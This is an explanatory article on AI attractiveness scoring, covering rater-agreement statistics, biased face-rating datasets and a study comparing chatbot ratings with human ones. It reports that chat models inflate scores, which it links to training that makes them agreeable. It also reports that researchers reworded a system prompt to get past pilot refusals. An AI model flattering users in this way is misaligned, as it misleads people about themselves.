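# Should multimodal AI models score or rank people's physical attractiveness?

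## What does an attractiveness score measure?

An attractiveness score is a number that rates a person's looks, usually from one photograph. Researchers and websites have collected such scores from human raters for decades, and since the mid-2000s computer scientists have trained software to predict them. Multimodal AI models, which take images as well as text and reply in text, now let anyone upload a photograph to a general assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok and ask how attractive the person in it is. People disagree about whether the assistant should answer. Much of that disagreement is about harm and fairness, but some of it is about whether a score can be right or wrong, because a score is only worth giving if it can.

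People ask for attractiveness scores in several ways. Someone may upload their own photograph for a verdict or advice, in which case the person who reads the score is also the one it affects. Someone may upload a picture of a date, a classmate or a stranger, who hasn't agreed to be scored and will probably never find out. A user may ask for several people to be ranked by looks, which always puts someone last. A business may run thousands of photographs through a model to sort profiles or applicants, without anyone reading the individual replies. These uses require different kinds of accuracy. A ranking only has to get the order right, while a score such as "you are a 6" also has to get the number right.

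### From pinpricks to chatbots

Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who founded eugenics, tried to make a beauty map of Britain. He walked through the streets with a needle and a piece of paper and secretly pricked a hole for each woman he passed, classing her as "attractive, indifferent, or repellent". Futility Closet's *Centers of Attraction* (2026) reprints his account of the method. He ranked London highest and Aberdeen lowest. In *Memories of My Life* Galton called this a "purely individual estimate", but defended it as consistent because repeated attempts on the same population gave similar results. Those results show that his own ratings were consistent, but not whether a second observer would have rated the women the same way.

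In 2008, the psychologists Viren Swami and Eliana Hernandez asked 461 Londoners to rate the attractiveness of men and women in each of the city's 33 boroughs. According to Futility Closet, the City of London, Westminster, and Kensington and Chelsea received the highest ratings, and ratings correlated with a borough's wealth but not with its residents' life expectancy. So even an accurate average of many people's ratings can reflect something other than faces.

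James Hong and Jim Young turned group averages into entertainment in 2000 with Hot or Not, a website where people posted photographs, strangers scored them from 1 to 10, and the site displayed the mean. In *Facial Attractiveness* (2006), Yael Eisenthal, Gideon Dror and Eytan Ruppin trained several algorithms to predict ratings from photographs. They used two sets of 92 photographs, all of young white women, according to Day and Fowler's *Computational Beauty Analysis* (2011). A single photographer took every picture in the first set under the same lighting, and the women wore neutral expressions and no glasses or jewellery. In a follow-up, *A Humanlike Predictor of Facial Attractiveness* (2006), Kagian, Dror and colleagues trained predictors on measures of each face's geometry, colour and texture, together with an average human score for the image. Researchers now call this task facial beauty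 prediction and define it as predicting a group's average rating. Averaging removes the disagreements between individual raters before training starts, so the software learns only the group's mean.

In May 2025 the Washington Post reported that people were uploading photographs to ChatGPT and asking for an honest opinion of their looks. Republic World's *AI Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) also covered the story, as did Government Technology's *Why are people asking ChatGPT to tell them if they’re hot?*, which mentions advice on everything from hair dye to Botox. A 32-year-old user in Australia, quoted in Al-Sibai's *Women With Body Image Issues Are Asking ChatGPT Something Terrible*, said she used it because "ChatGPT brings a level of objectivity you can’t get in real life." Another user spent roughly $200 on its suggestions. The Forrester analyst Emily Pfeiffer was much more critical,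 saying that AI "just echoes what it’s seen online". Specialised face-rating apps and websites serve the same demand. *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (Grandas, Cely-Acosta and colleagues, 2026), a study from Qoves, a company that itself sells beauty advice, reports that there were several dozen by 2026.

The Australian user has a point that friends flatter and a chatbot has no friendship to protect, but that doesn't make the chatbot's score objective. An objective measurement comes out the same whoever takes it, and psychologists have studied in some detail how much attractiveness ratings depend on the rater.

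### The parts of a rating

Suppose that many people rate many photographs on a scale from 1 to 7. One can then write each single rating as a sum:

*rating = overall average + face + leniency + private taste + noise*

The overall average is the mean of all the ratings. The face term is how far the group's average rating of this face is above or below that mean, and it captures shared taste, the part of the ratings on which people agree. Leniency is a rater's tendency to rate all faces high or low. Private taste is how much higher or lower this rater rates this face than expected from shared taste and the rater's leniency. Noise is the remaining variation, from causes such as mood, inattention or a slip of the finger.

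In a hypothetical example, the overall average rating is 3.0, and the group rates one face a point higher than that. A strict rater (−0.5) who especially likes this kind of face (+0.8) sees it on a bad day (−0.3). The rating is 3.0 + 1.0 − 0.5 + 0.8 − 0.3 = 4.0. Another rater could give the same 4.0 through a completely different combination of these effects.

Separating private taste from noise takes a second round of ratings. A rater's surprisingly high mark for one face could be real liking or an accident, but if the rater gives it again a week later, it is probably liking. Leniency is harder to interpret, because someone who marks everyone low may find people less attractive or may just use the scale differently, and we can't tell which from the ratings alone. For that reason, *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces*, a study that uses the same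 kind of breakdown, counts only the rater-by-target part as personal taste and leaves leniency out.

### How much of taste is shared

The psychologist Johannes Hönekopp applied this breakdown to faces in 2006. Earlier researchers had reported very high agreement, mostly based on Cronbach's alpha, which measures how reliable the average of a group's ratings is. Hönekopp pointed out that this average can be reliable even when the raters disagree a great deal. He proposed a "beholder index", the share of stable taste that is private, and found it to be about one half. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* (Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie, 2018) gives the figure from his first experiment as 0.49, and notes that alpha could be as high as .95 even when stable taste is half private and half shared.

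*Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016) repeated the method in Vienna and has the clearest published numbers. Ninety-five heterosexual women, mostly psychology undergraduates, rated 100 photographs of white men's faces on a 7-point scale, then rated them again a week later. Half of the women were told to follow their own taste. Their ratings broke down as follows, with small effects of the testing session making up the remainder.

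| Part of the rating | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Face (shared taste) | 1.18 | 45% |
| Private taste | 0.68 | 26% |
| Leniency | 0.26 | 10% |
| Noise | 0.48 | 18% |

The measured share of common taste in attractiveness ratings depends on which sources of variation are counted. If leniency is only a habit of scale use, it is left out, and private taste accounts for 0.68 out of 1.86, or 36%, while shared taste accounts for 64%. If leniency is a real difference in how attractive people find others, it counts as private taste, which rises to 44%. If noise is counted too, shared taste falls to 45% of the total variation in ratings. Each figure correctly answers a slightly different question, so a headline figure is close to useless without its definition.

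Kramer and colleagues make the same point by applying two formulas to one set of ratings. Ten students twice rated the attractiveness of 200 people, half of them unfamiliar to the students. For the unfamiliar faces, the beholder index implies that 69% of taste is shared. Squaring the average correlation between two raters, another common method, gives 37%. An older review, *Facial attractiveness*, attributes about 25% of the total variation to agreement between judges, 25% to individual taste and 50% to judges' inconsistency with themselves.

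The choice of faces also matters, because raters agree more easily when the faces vary widely in age and attractiveness. Hönekopp's faces covered ages 16 to 37. Kramer and colleagues estimate that theirs ran from about 20 to 70, and they suggest this may be why they found less private taste than he did (0.31 against 0.49). The Vienna team picked a varied set because Hönekopp had warned that a uniform one could exaggerate private taste. Grandas and colleagues cite both Hönekopp and the Vienna study for a split of 60% shared to 40% private taste, which is accurate for the Vienna study but oversimplifies Hönekopp's results. *Facial attractiveness* gives beauty contestants as an example of a group so alike that individual taste counts for more. Individual taste would also count for more if a user asked a model to rank five friends of the same age and style.

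Laura Germine, Jeremy Wilmer and colleagues studied where private taste comes from. According to Wellesley College's *New Study Shows Opinions About Beauty Are Shaped By Past Experiences* (2015), they first tested the preferences of more than 35,000 volunteers online, then had 547 pairs of identical twins and 214 pairs of same-sex non-identical twins rate 200 faces. Two people picked at random shared about half of their preferences. Identical twins, who have the same genes and the same family, also differed widely. Because genes and upbringing explained so little, Wilmer attributed most private taste to experiences that even twins do not share, such as a first boyfriend or girlfriend, though the team had not identified which experiences matter.

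"Very little" may slightly understate the influence of genes. Bignardi, Smit and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared*, cite a heritability of 22% for the face preferences in that study. They then re-analysed its data to measure how generous each twin's ratings were overall and how closely each twin's taste matched the average. Across faces, scenes and abstract images, genes accounted for 26% to 41% of the differences on these measures, except that typicality of taste in abstract images showed no genetic effect. They also attributed 44% of the variance in face ratings to the individual rater. The nearest equivalent in the Vienna table, private taste plus leniency, is 36%.

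### One person, many photographs

All of these studies treat a photograph as if it were the person. Jenkins, White and colleagues (2011) tested this assumption in *Variability in photos of the same face*. They downloaded 20 photographs of each of 20 Dutch celebrities and asked 20 male and 20 female British students, none of whom knew the celebrities, whether each picture was attractive. A photograph's score was the number of men, or of women, out of 20 who said yes. Scores varied more between pictures of one person than between people. For any two of the celebrities, the researchers could find a pair of photographs that reversed the students' general preference between them.

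That sentence is based on a sample of twenty public figures, whose photographs came straight from an image search and so varied in lighting, angle and expression. A yes-or-no vote is also a coarse measure, and women said no to the men so often that the men's scores bunched near the bottom and the test for an effect of the photograph was not statistically significant. But *Misleading first impressions* (2014) supports the general finding. It reports that, for a variety of social judgements, different images of one person vary as much as images of different people do, or more. In Gogan, Beaudry and Oldmeadow's *Within-Person Variability in First Impressions From Faces*, 95 people rated 20 photographs of each of 17 individuals. Ratings of attractiveness tended to shift less from picture to picture than ratings of dominance, and less still compared with trustworthiness, so attractiveness may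 be the most stable of the three impressions, though it still varies between photographs of the same person.

Facial expression alone can change an attractiveness score considerably. *An Adult Developmental Approach to Perceived Facial Attractiveness and Distinctiveness* analyzed 134,942 ratings, which averaged about 37 points, and found that a happy expression added 6 points compared with a neutral one, while a disgusted expression subtracted 12. For comparison, the standard deviation between faces was about 9 points.

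The sum for a rating therefore needs another term for the photograph. Some celebrities still scored well above others when Jenkins and colleagues averaged the ratings of each one's 20 pictures, which suggests that ratings also reflect something stable about the person. But a user who uploads a single selfie and asks "how attractive am I?" is asking about themselves in general, and other pictures of them could get very different ratings.

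### The same order, different numbers

Two raters can agree in one sense and disagree in another. Rank agreement is how far they put faces in the same order, whatever numbers they use. Absolute agreement is how far they give the same face the same number. Here are five faces as a generous rater and a strict rater might score them:

| Face | Generous rater | Strict rater |
|---|---|---|
| V | 7 | 5 |
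| W | 6 | 4 |
| X | 5 | 3 |
| Y | 4 | 2 |
| Z | 3 | 1 |

The two raters rank the faces in the same order, with a correlation of 1, but they never give the same face the same number. One rater puts face X above the middle of the scale and the other puts it below. The usual measure of absolute agreement, the intraclass correlation, divides the variance between faces by the total variance from faces, raters and noise. Here it is 2.5 / (2.5 + 2.0 + 0), or 0.56.

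Which kind matters depends on the purpose, as Kramer and colleagues explain. Someone who wants the two best-looking of the five gets V and W from either rater. Someone who accepts everyone who scores at least 5 gets three people from the generous rater and one from the strict rater. The choice of rater also matters to a business that sets a cut-off and to a teenager who wants to know whether a 5 is good.

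Real raters behave rather like the ones in the table. In *An Adult Developmental Approach*, the general level of raters' scores varied with a standard deviation of 15 points, compared with 9 points between faces. Bignardi and colleagues found that the main dimension along which people differ in their ratings was almost identical to generosity, the tendency to give high scores, with a correlation above 0.99. Among the 2,513 people who had rated the 102 faces used by Grandas and colleagues, the average rank correlation between two individuals was only .35, and their absolute agreement was .27.

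In the Vienna experiment, the other half of the women were told to ignore their own taste and rate each face as other people in general would. Their average scores ordered the faces almost exactly as the first group's did, with a correlation of .98, but they scored the faces higher, at 3.79 on average against 2.97. They got the order right but overestimated how attractive the other women found the faces, though some of the gap may be a real belief about a wider population, since "others in general" need not mean other Viennese psychology students. Any person or machine estimating public opinion could make the same error, and a correlation would not reveal it.

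### What a score can be right about

People also guess age from faces. In Kramer and colleagues' data, shared taste accounts for 82% of age ratings on unfamiliar faces by the beholder index, only moderately more than the 69% for attractiveness. But a guess about age can be checked against a birth certificate, and attractiveness has no equivalent record. Researchers explain agreement about attractiveness by features such as symmetry, youth and closeness to the average face, but they found those features by correlating them with ratings, so an attractiveness score still has to be checked against ratings.

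One can check a group's average rating quite precisely. Leniency, private taste and noise differ from rater to rater, so they largely cancel out as raters are added. Based on the Vienna figures, if one averages the ratings of 47 women, about half the sample, the faces account for about 98% of the variance in those averages that affects the ranking. This averaging makes alpha high, but it also makes alpha misleading, because alpha can be high even when individual raters barely agree. Kramer and colleagues, citing Hönekopp, note that a trait on which two raters correlate at only 0.10 would reach an alpha of 0.90 with 80 raters.

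A score can be an excellent estimate of what a group thinks and still be a poor guide to what one person, such as a particular date, will think. The square root of the sum of private taste, leniency and noise in the Vienna table is about 1.2 points on a 7-point scale. That is how far one woman's rating of a face typically falls from the group's mean for that face. The faces themselves typically differ from one another by slightly less, about 1.1 points.

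An attractiveness score also depends on which group does the rating. In *Cross-Cultural Agreement in Facial Attractiveness Preferences*, African and Scottish observers' ratings correlated fairly well for Scottish faces (.75) but much less for African faces (.49). Alpha was above .92 within every group, so each group's average was reliable, but the averages for African faces differed noticeably between groups. A model that perfectly predicted one group's averages for those faces would therefore be wrong about the other's. Observers also gave higher ratings to people they knew, and the researchers removed those ratings before the analysis. Strangers are therefore likely to give lower scores than friends would, and politeness is probably not the only reason.

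An attractiveness score can accurately describe a named group's average opinion of one photograph. "Your attractiveness is 6 out of 10" specifies neither the group nor the photograph, so nobody could say what would prove it wrong. Specifying both makes the claim testable. For example, anyone could test the claim "Scottish students who have never met you would give this picture about 4 out of 7 on average" by asking enough of those students to rate the picture.

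## Whose taste do the datasets and AI beauty contests record?

If an attractiveness score can only be right about a named group's opinion, it matters which groups' opinions the software has learned. Dedicated face-rating models learn them from a collection of photographs, each with a label. Whoever builds the collection chooses the faces, finds people to rate them, gives those people a scale, and turns their ratings into one label per face. The model receives only the photographs and labels, so it learns the result of these choices without any record of them.

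Three collections come up repeatedly. *SCUT-FBP5500* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2018) contains 5,500 rated faces from the South China University of Technology. *MEBeauty* (Lebedeva, Guo and Ying, 2022) has multi-ethnic faces and a more varied group of raters. CelebA, from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, is a much larger set of celebrity photographs. *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014) introduced its more than eight million labels, which include a yes or no for "Attractive" on every photograph.

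| | SCUT-FBP5500 | MEBeauty | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 4,000 Asian, 1,500 Caucasian; half of each female | 1,000 Caucasian, 350 Asian, 300 each Black, Hispanic, Indian and Middle Eastern; 53% female | 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities |
| Raters | 60 Asian volunteers aged 18 to 27 | 593 people, most of unrecorded ethnicity | Reportedly 50 paid people aged 20 to 30 from mainland China |
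| Scale | 1 to 5 | 1 to 10 | Yes or no |
| Ratings per face | 60 | About 28 | Unpublished |
| Label | Plain average | Average corrected for leniency | Yes or no, by an unpublished method |

### Sixty volunteers

Liang and colleagues took most of their pictures from the internet. The pictures show people aged 15 to 60 looking straight at the camera, with a neutral expression and nothing covering their faces. The number of ratings (45,000 for 750 Caucasian women, for example) implies that every volunteer rated every face, so a strict volunteer lowers all the averages equally and doesn't change the order.

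The volunteers rated Asian women, Asian men, Caucasian women and Caucasian men as four separate sets. They may have judged each face against the others in its set, and if so, a 3 for a man needn't mean the same as a 3 for a woman. About 10% of the faces came up twice, and volunteers whose two scores didn't match well enough had to rate again. Each face's label is the average of its 60 scores. The paper calls this average the "ground-truth", which in machine learning only means the value a model should predict, but readers could easily take it to mean the truth about the face.

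Liang and colleagues argue that the labels are reliable because only 0.3% to 0.4% of ratings were outliers. They define an outlier as a rating more than 2 points from the face's average. This is weak evidence on a scale from 1 to 5. If a face averages 3, even a 1 or a 5 is only 2 points away, so that face can't have an outlier. The standard deviations are more informative. They mostly fall between 0.6 and 0.7, so a typical volunteer's rating was more than half a point from the average.

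The paper also reports that these Asian raters agreed more about Asian faces than about Caucasian ones. The correlations for men's faces support this (0.78 for Asian faces and 0.74 for Caucasian ones), but those for women's faces, with all the raters taken together, do not (0.785 and 0.788). The raters' narrow age range may matter more. All of them were 27 or younger, while some of the people pictured are 60, so for the older faces, a model trained on this collection estimates how attractive people in their early twenties find them.

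### A multi-ethnic collection

The MEBeauty dataset covers six ethnic groups, but 39% of its faces are Caucasian. *Personalized facial beauty assessment* (Lebedeva, Ying and Guo, 2022) also breaks the faces down by age. The dataset includes 197 children under 14, which is hard to justify in a collection of attractiveness ratings.

Published figures differ on how many people rated each image in *MEBeauty*. Hamel and Busch (2025) give about 300 in *Analysis of Bias in Deep Learning Facial Beauty Regressors*, but the dataset card for the current release lists 68,868 attractiveness ratings for about 2,460 images, or roughly 28 each. Individual scores typically differ from a face's average by about 2 points on the 10-point scale, so an average of 28 ratings would shift by about 0.4 points from one random group of raters to another.

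Because each face went to a different group of raters, differences in leniency no longer cancel out. Two equally well-liked faces could get different averages just because one had stricter raters. The current release estimates each rater's leniency and removes it before averaging, which changes some faces' scores by as much as 1.2 points. Models trained on the original averages also learned the errors that this correction removes.

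Most raters' ethnicity is missing, so although the faces are multi-ethnic, nobody can check for most of the ratings what Black raters, for example, thought of Black faces. Lebedeva and colleagues also found that individual ratings followed the average less closely for Hispanic and Black faces than for Asian and Caucasian ones, and less closely for men (a correlation of 0.54) than for women (0.62). The average is therefore a poorer summary of opinion for the groups with fewer faces in most collections.

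*Cross-cultural perception of female facial appearance* has a design that would answer such questions. Its researchers photographed 36 women from each of five ethnic groups, in China, France, India, Japan and South Africa, and recruited 120 raters from each group. This makes it possible to compare how each group rates its own faces and those of the others. But 180 faces are far too few to train a modern network from scratch.

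### Yes or no

CelebA's makers wrote only that "a professional labeling company" supplied the labels. *Fairness GAN* (2018) contains a secondhand description of the labellers as 50 paid men and women aged 20 to 30 from mainland China. Neither account covers how many people judged each photograph or what happened when they disagreed.

Disagreement was probably common. For *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two people independently label 1,000 of the photographs. They disagreed about eyeglasses on 3 photographs, about whether the person was male on 23, and about "Attractive" on 377. Two people tossing coins would have disagreed on about 500. The researchers also found 5,068 pairs of duplicate photographs in CelebA. In 482 of these pairs, one copy is labelled attractive and the other isn't. That rate of disagreement is much lower than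 the one between the two new labellers, perhaps because one worker often labelled both copies.

The "Attractive" label also follows different patterns for men and women. Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, grouped the other 39 labels by which ones tend to occur together. One group combines youth, make-up and smiling, and another combines signs of ageing, facial hair, larger body size and neckties. Women got the "Attractive" label more often than men overall, but moving from the youthful group to the ageing and masculine one reduced a woman's odds of getting it much more than a man's. Models that Park and He trained to predict the label learned a related pattern, in which labels for larger body size counted against women and made little difference for men. Comparing only the overall rates for women and men would have missed these differences.

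### What the trained models pick up

Hamel and Busch trained one network on SCUT-FBP5500 and another on MEBeauty, then tested each on the other's faces. The SCUT network's average squared error tripled when it predicted MEBeauty's ratings, and the MEBeauty network's error roughly doubled on SCUT-FBP5500. The two datasets differ in their photographs as well as their raters, so taste explains only part of the increase in error.

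They then compared ethnic groups using two standards. *Distributional parity* requires a model to give similar scores to each group. *Error parity* requires it to be equally accurate for each group, whatever scores the raters gave. The table shows their results for the SCUT network on MEBeauty's faces, with all scores converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The last column is the human raters' average score, calculated by subtracting the error from the prediction.

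| Group | Mean prediction | Mean error | Implied human mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.56 | −0.02 | 0.58 |
| Black | 0.56 | +0.04 | 0.52 |
| Caucasian | 0.65 | +0.03 | 0.62 |
| Hispanic | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.63 |
| Indian | 0.60 | −0.02 | 0.62 |
| Middle Eastern | 0.66 | +0.07 | 0.59 |

The network overrated Middle Eastern faces the most, by about 0.6 points on the original 10-point scale. It gave Black faces a low average, but the human raters gave them a lower one. The gap between the highest and lowest groups is 0.10 for the network and 0.11 for the humans, so in this test the network reproduced a gap of about the same size but ordered the groups differently. We can't attribute the differences in the human scores to prejudice alone, because a group would score lower with any raters if the photographs chosen for it happened to be older or less flattering.

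Hamel and Busch also ran both networks on FairFace, a collection of more than 80,000 faces balanced by race, and concluded that the networks may amplify society's biases. Almost every pair of groups differed significantly, but with that many faces, even very small differences are statistically significant. The group averages ranged only from 0.46 to 0.50 for one network and from 0.53 to 0.56 for the other. FairFace also has no attractiveness ratings to compare the predictions with, so it can't be used to measure amplification.

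There is less evidence on accuracy by sex, and Hamel and Busch report none. In Liang and colleagues' original tests, a simple model that used only facial proportions ranked Asian women slightly more accurately than Asian men (a correlation of 0.71 against 0.69), but its average error was larger for the women (0.39 points against 0.36), so which sex it scored better depends on the measure. *Person Perception Biases Exposed* (2020) reports a slightly higher error in a repeat of its SCUT test with only Caucasian faces, and attributes the increase to the small number of those faces.

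*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of the three collections. The study, which focused mainly on faces made by image generators, scored the same images with three models, one trained on each collection. The three sets of scores correlated at only 0.41 to 0.51. On photographs of real people, White faces scored higher than Black faces by 0.23 standard deviations with the SCUT model, 0.38 with the MEBeauty model and 0.03 with the CelebA model. The choice of training collection can therefore determine whether the scores show a noticeable racial gap.

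The choice of dataset can even reverse which sex scores higher. On generated faces, the SCUT model scored men slightly higher than women (0.15 standard deviations), while the MEBeauty model scored women 0.92 standard deviations higher. People usually rate women's faces higher, according to research that Grandas and colleagues cite. The SCUT model may differ because SCUT's raters judged men and women in separate sets, so they weren't comparing one sex with the other.

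Alvero and colleagues also asked 550 American adults to rate 1,374 of the images. The SCUT model's scores had correlated at 0.92 with SCUT's own raters on faces it hadn't seen, but the correlation with the Americans' ratings was 0.48. Many of these images were AI-generated, which probably made the task harder, but a developer who advertised the 0.92 would still greatly overstate the model's accuracy to American customers.

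### Robot juries

*Server, server in the cloud. Who is the fairest in the crowd?* (2017) describes Beauty.AI, which Youth Laboratories, a start-up specialising in ageing research, launched in 2016 as the first beauty contest judged by robots. Thousands of people submitted selfies through the company's app. The judging software drew partly on the company's work on detecting wrinkles and monitoring skin. The 44 winners, men and women, were "mostly white and young". Social media users called the result racist, and the contest went offline. The company later relaunched it as Diversity.AI, in a somewhat more socially sensitive form.

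The winners' youth is easy to explain, because software that looks for wrinkles will favour people without them. Their skin colour means little unless we also know the entrants'. Suppose that 40 of the 44 winners were white. If 90% of the entrants were white, a draw that ignored skin colour would also produce about 40 white winners. If only half the entrants were white, such a draw would produce at least 40 white winners less than once in a hundred million contests.

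Even the entrants' racial make-up could only show that a disparity existed, not what caused it. It could have come from the ratings used to build the software, from too few dark-skinned faces in the training data, or from a skin detector that mistakes shadows for blemishes on dark skin in poor light. Selfies taken with worse cameras would also score lower, whoever was in them. To tell these causes apart, someone would have to test each algorithm separately on photographs matched for age, lighting and camera. Using a machine as the judge didn't protect the organisers from an accusation of racism or give them an obvious way to answer it.

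An app called #HowHot went viral in January of the same year. Graduate students from a computer vision lab at ETH Zurich had built an attractiveness detector for their dating service, Blinq, and then gave it its own website. DW's *#Howhot app decides your attractiveness quotient* (2016) describes how users uploaded a photograph and within seconds received an estimate of their age and a rating of their looks. The app rated Mr. Peanut, an advertising mascot, "nice", and gave the television cook Nigella Lawson a poor rating. Blinq told users that attractiveness "differs from culture to culture" and that they shouldn't take the results too seriously. The warning was fair, but users couldn't apply it because the app didn't say which culture's taste its ratings reflected.

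### Taste from captions

A general multimodal model can acquire a taste without any attractiveness ratings. Grandas and colleagues explain that companies keep the training of their commercial models secret, so open research models are the best guide to how this works. Developers begin by collecting images and their accompanying text from the web, often billions of pairs. Much of the text is alt text, the short description that a web page supplies for people who can't see the picture. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) describes how the non-profit LAION assembled 5.86 billion such pairs from archived web pages.

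In a widely used method called CLIP, one network turns each image into a list of numbers and another does the same for each caption. Training adjusts both networks so that an image's list is similar to its own caption's list and different from those of other captions. The image network therefore learns to detect whatever in a picture helps predict its caption. If web pages often describe one kind of face as "stunning" and another as "kindly" or "tired", the network will give new faces of the first kind lists similar to the one for "stunning", even though nobody ever scored them. A chat assistant built on such a network can draw on those associations when it rates a face out of 10, since people also tend to give high numbers to the faces they call "stunning".

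One could in principle list the people who rated the faces in a rating dataset. For a multimodal chat model, the nearest equivalent is everyone who wrote a caption in its training data. Grandas and colleagues describe this material as largely English-language and Western, with many stock photographs and celebrities. Many captions are also meant to sell something. A shop won't describe the person modelling its coat as plain, and a picture agency has no reason to record that an actor looked worse than usual. Captions may therefore contain a lot of praise and little of the indifference people express when they rate strangers from 1 to 7. Later training, in which people reward the replies they prefer, can make a model even more agreeable. Because there is no table of ratings to inspect, researchers can learn how chat models treat different groups of faces only by testing the finished models.

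Small groups of raters can also influence these models through the filters used to select training data. Developers chose training images for early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion with the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a program that scores how good a picture looks. The program was trained on scores that came mainly from English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. Taylor and colleagues compared about 1.2 billion images that scored at least 4.5 with the roughly 625,000 that scored at least 6.5. In the higher group, captions mentioned women more often than chance would predict, and men or LGBTQ+ people less often. This shows how a few people's preferences can determine which images a model is trained on, though the program scores pictures rather than faces, so the result isn't evidence that it rates women as more attractive. Companies mostly haven't disclosed whether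 they trained chat assistants on similarly filtered images.

### When the crowd is prejudiced

Someone might accept all of this and still see no problem, because a person who asks how they'll do on a dating app wants to know what its users will think. If those users are prejudiced, a prediction that leaves out the prejudice will be wrong.

This is a good argument for that question if the model has learned the opinions of the people the user is asking about. The raters in these collections were sixty young volunteers, hundreds of people of mostly unrecorded ethnicity, and perhaps fifty paid labellers in China. A user in Manchester or Nairobi didn't ask what any of these groups think, so the argument doesn't support a generic beauty score.

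Suppose, though, that the crowd is the right one, and that it rates darker-skinned faces half a point lower on a 7-point scale than otherwise identical lighter-skinned ones. A model predicts 3.5 for a photograph that would have got 4.0 with lighter skin. "People on this app would give this picture about 3.5" accurately describes their opinion, and the model could add that skin colour lowered the score by half a point. Saying "You are a 3.5" instead would present the raters' prejudice as a fact about the person's face. The dataset card for *MEBeauty* makes this distinction, calling its scores "people's opinions, not facts about the people in the images".

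Several crowds can share a prejudice, so a low score from all of them doesn't necessarily reflect the face. In Alvero and colleagues' comparison, the three models did not all rank the same group of generated faces first, but all three put the Ethiopian, Black and Nigerian faces in the bottom three places. The image generators may have contributed by drawing those faces less flatteringly. Agreement shows only that an opinion is widespread, not why people hold it. Even if attractiveness consists of people's reactions, the score describes those reactions and would change if people's attitudes did, even though the face stayed the same.

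The distinction also affects how developers should test a model. If raters score two groups differently, a model that satisfies distributional parity misreports their scores. To report them faithfully, a model needs error parity, and the SCUT network fails that test on Middle Eastern faces because it overstates how attractive MEBeauty's raters found them. Hamel and Busch want distributional parity between all groups in addition to error parity. That makes sense for software that sorts people, where groups with lower scores get chosen less often, but less sense for an assistant asked about a particular crowd's opinion.

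Careful wording has no effect on software that acts on a score. Taylor and colleagues call for descriptive measures of taste in place of prescriptive ones, and the LAION filter shows how a descriptive measure can become prescriptive. A score of 5 may be a reasonable estimate of how much certain photographers and enthusiasts would like a picture. If a developer sets the cut-off at 6.5, the filter removes that picture from the training set, and those people's opinion becomes a rule. Beauty.AI did the same when it used its entrants' scores to choose winners.

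## How closely do current models match human ratings?

Grandas and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of general chat models with human raters. They used the Face Research Lab London Set, which contains 102 public photographs of people facing the camera with neutral expressions, in the same lighting. An online sample of 2,513 volunteers had already scored the faces from 1 ("much less attractive than average") to 7 ("much more attractive than average"). The researchers asked GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.20 to score the faces on the same scale, showing them one photograph at a time with no memory of the others.

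Some of the models refused in pilot tests, so the team added a system prompt, which is an instruction that a developer gives a model before the user's message. The prompt described the task as rating faces on "standard psychological scales" and required replies to contain only a number. After that, only Claude refused, in 10 of its 612 calls. The results therefore describe the scores that models give under this instruction, and an ordinary user who asks the same question may get a refusal.

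All five researchers work for Qoves, which sells beauty advice, and most of them own part of the company. Qoves stands to benefit from a finding that free chatbots inflate scores. But the team registered its analysis plan in advance and used public photographs, so a critic could repeat the test. The study left out newer flagship models such as GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which were available months before it appeared in August 2026.

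### High scores in roughly the right order

| Rater | Average score (1 to 7) | Rank correlation with the average human score | Reliability of a single call | Calls needed for .95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One volunteer | 3.02 | .59 | | |
| GPT-5.3 | 4.41 | about .75 | .79 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.53 | about .75 | .79 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.69 | about .75 | .70 | 9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 5.21 | .58 | .32 | 41 |

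Every model scored the faces higher than the volunteers did. Converted to a 1-to-10 scale, the average ratings were about 4.0 from the volunteers, 6.1 from GPT and 7.3 from Grok. Absolute agreement between a model and a single volunteer was therefore poor, ranging from .08 for Grok to .19, compared with .27 between two volunteers.

The models were much better at ranking the faces. GPT, Claude and Gemini predicted the volunteers' average ranking more closely than a typical volunteer did. The comparison slightly favors the models, because each volunteer scored each face once, while the researchers averaged at least six calls per model. The models correlated much less with any one volunteer than with the average, at .43 to .46 (.33 for Grok), though two volunteers correlated with each other at only .35.

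The scores from GPT, Claude and Gemini were also similar to one another, with absolute agreement of .67 to .81. But the models share the same upward error, so their agreement is very weak evidence of how people would score a photograph. A user who gets a 5 from ChatGPT and another 5 from Claude as a second opinion could still get a lower score from people.

Whether the models overrated the faces depends on the standard used. The scale labeled 4 as average, but the volunteers' mean score was 3.02, so they judged the typical face in the set to be below average. If the people photographed look about as good as people in general, the mean should be about 4, and three of the four models came closer to that than the volunteers did. The volunteers may have scored the faces low because they were comparing these plain, unsmiling photographs with the more flattering ones people usually share. But a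 user who wants to know what strangers would say needs a score close to the volunteers' ratings, and the models' scores were higher than those.

### What one call is worth

A chat model chooses its output partly at random, so the same photograph can get a 4 on one call and a 5 on the next. The reliability of a single call is the share of the variation in a model's scores that comes from consistent differences between faces. For Grok, this share is .32, so about two thirds of the variation in its single-call scores is due to chance.

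Averaging several calls cancels out some of the chance. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average, *R*, from the reliability of one call, *r*, and the number of calls, *k*:

*R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)*

Gemini's single-call reliability is .70, so reaching the researchers' target of .95 takes nine calls (6.3 / 6.6 = .955). Eight calls fall just short (5.6 / 5.9 = .949). The same calculation gives six calls each for GPT and Claude, and 41 for Grok.

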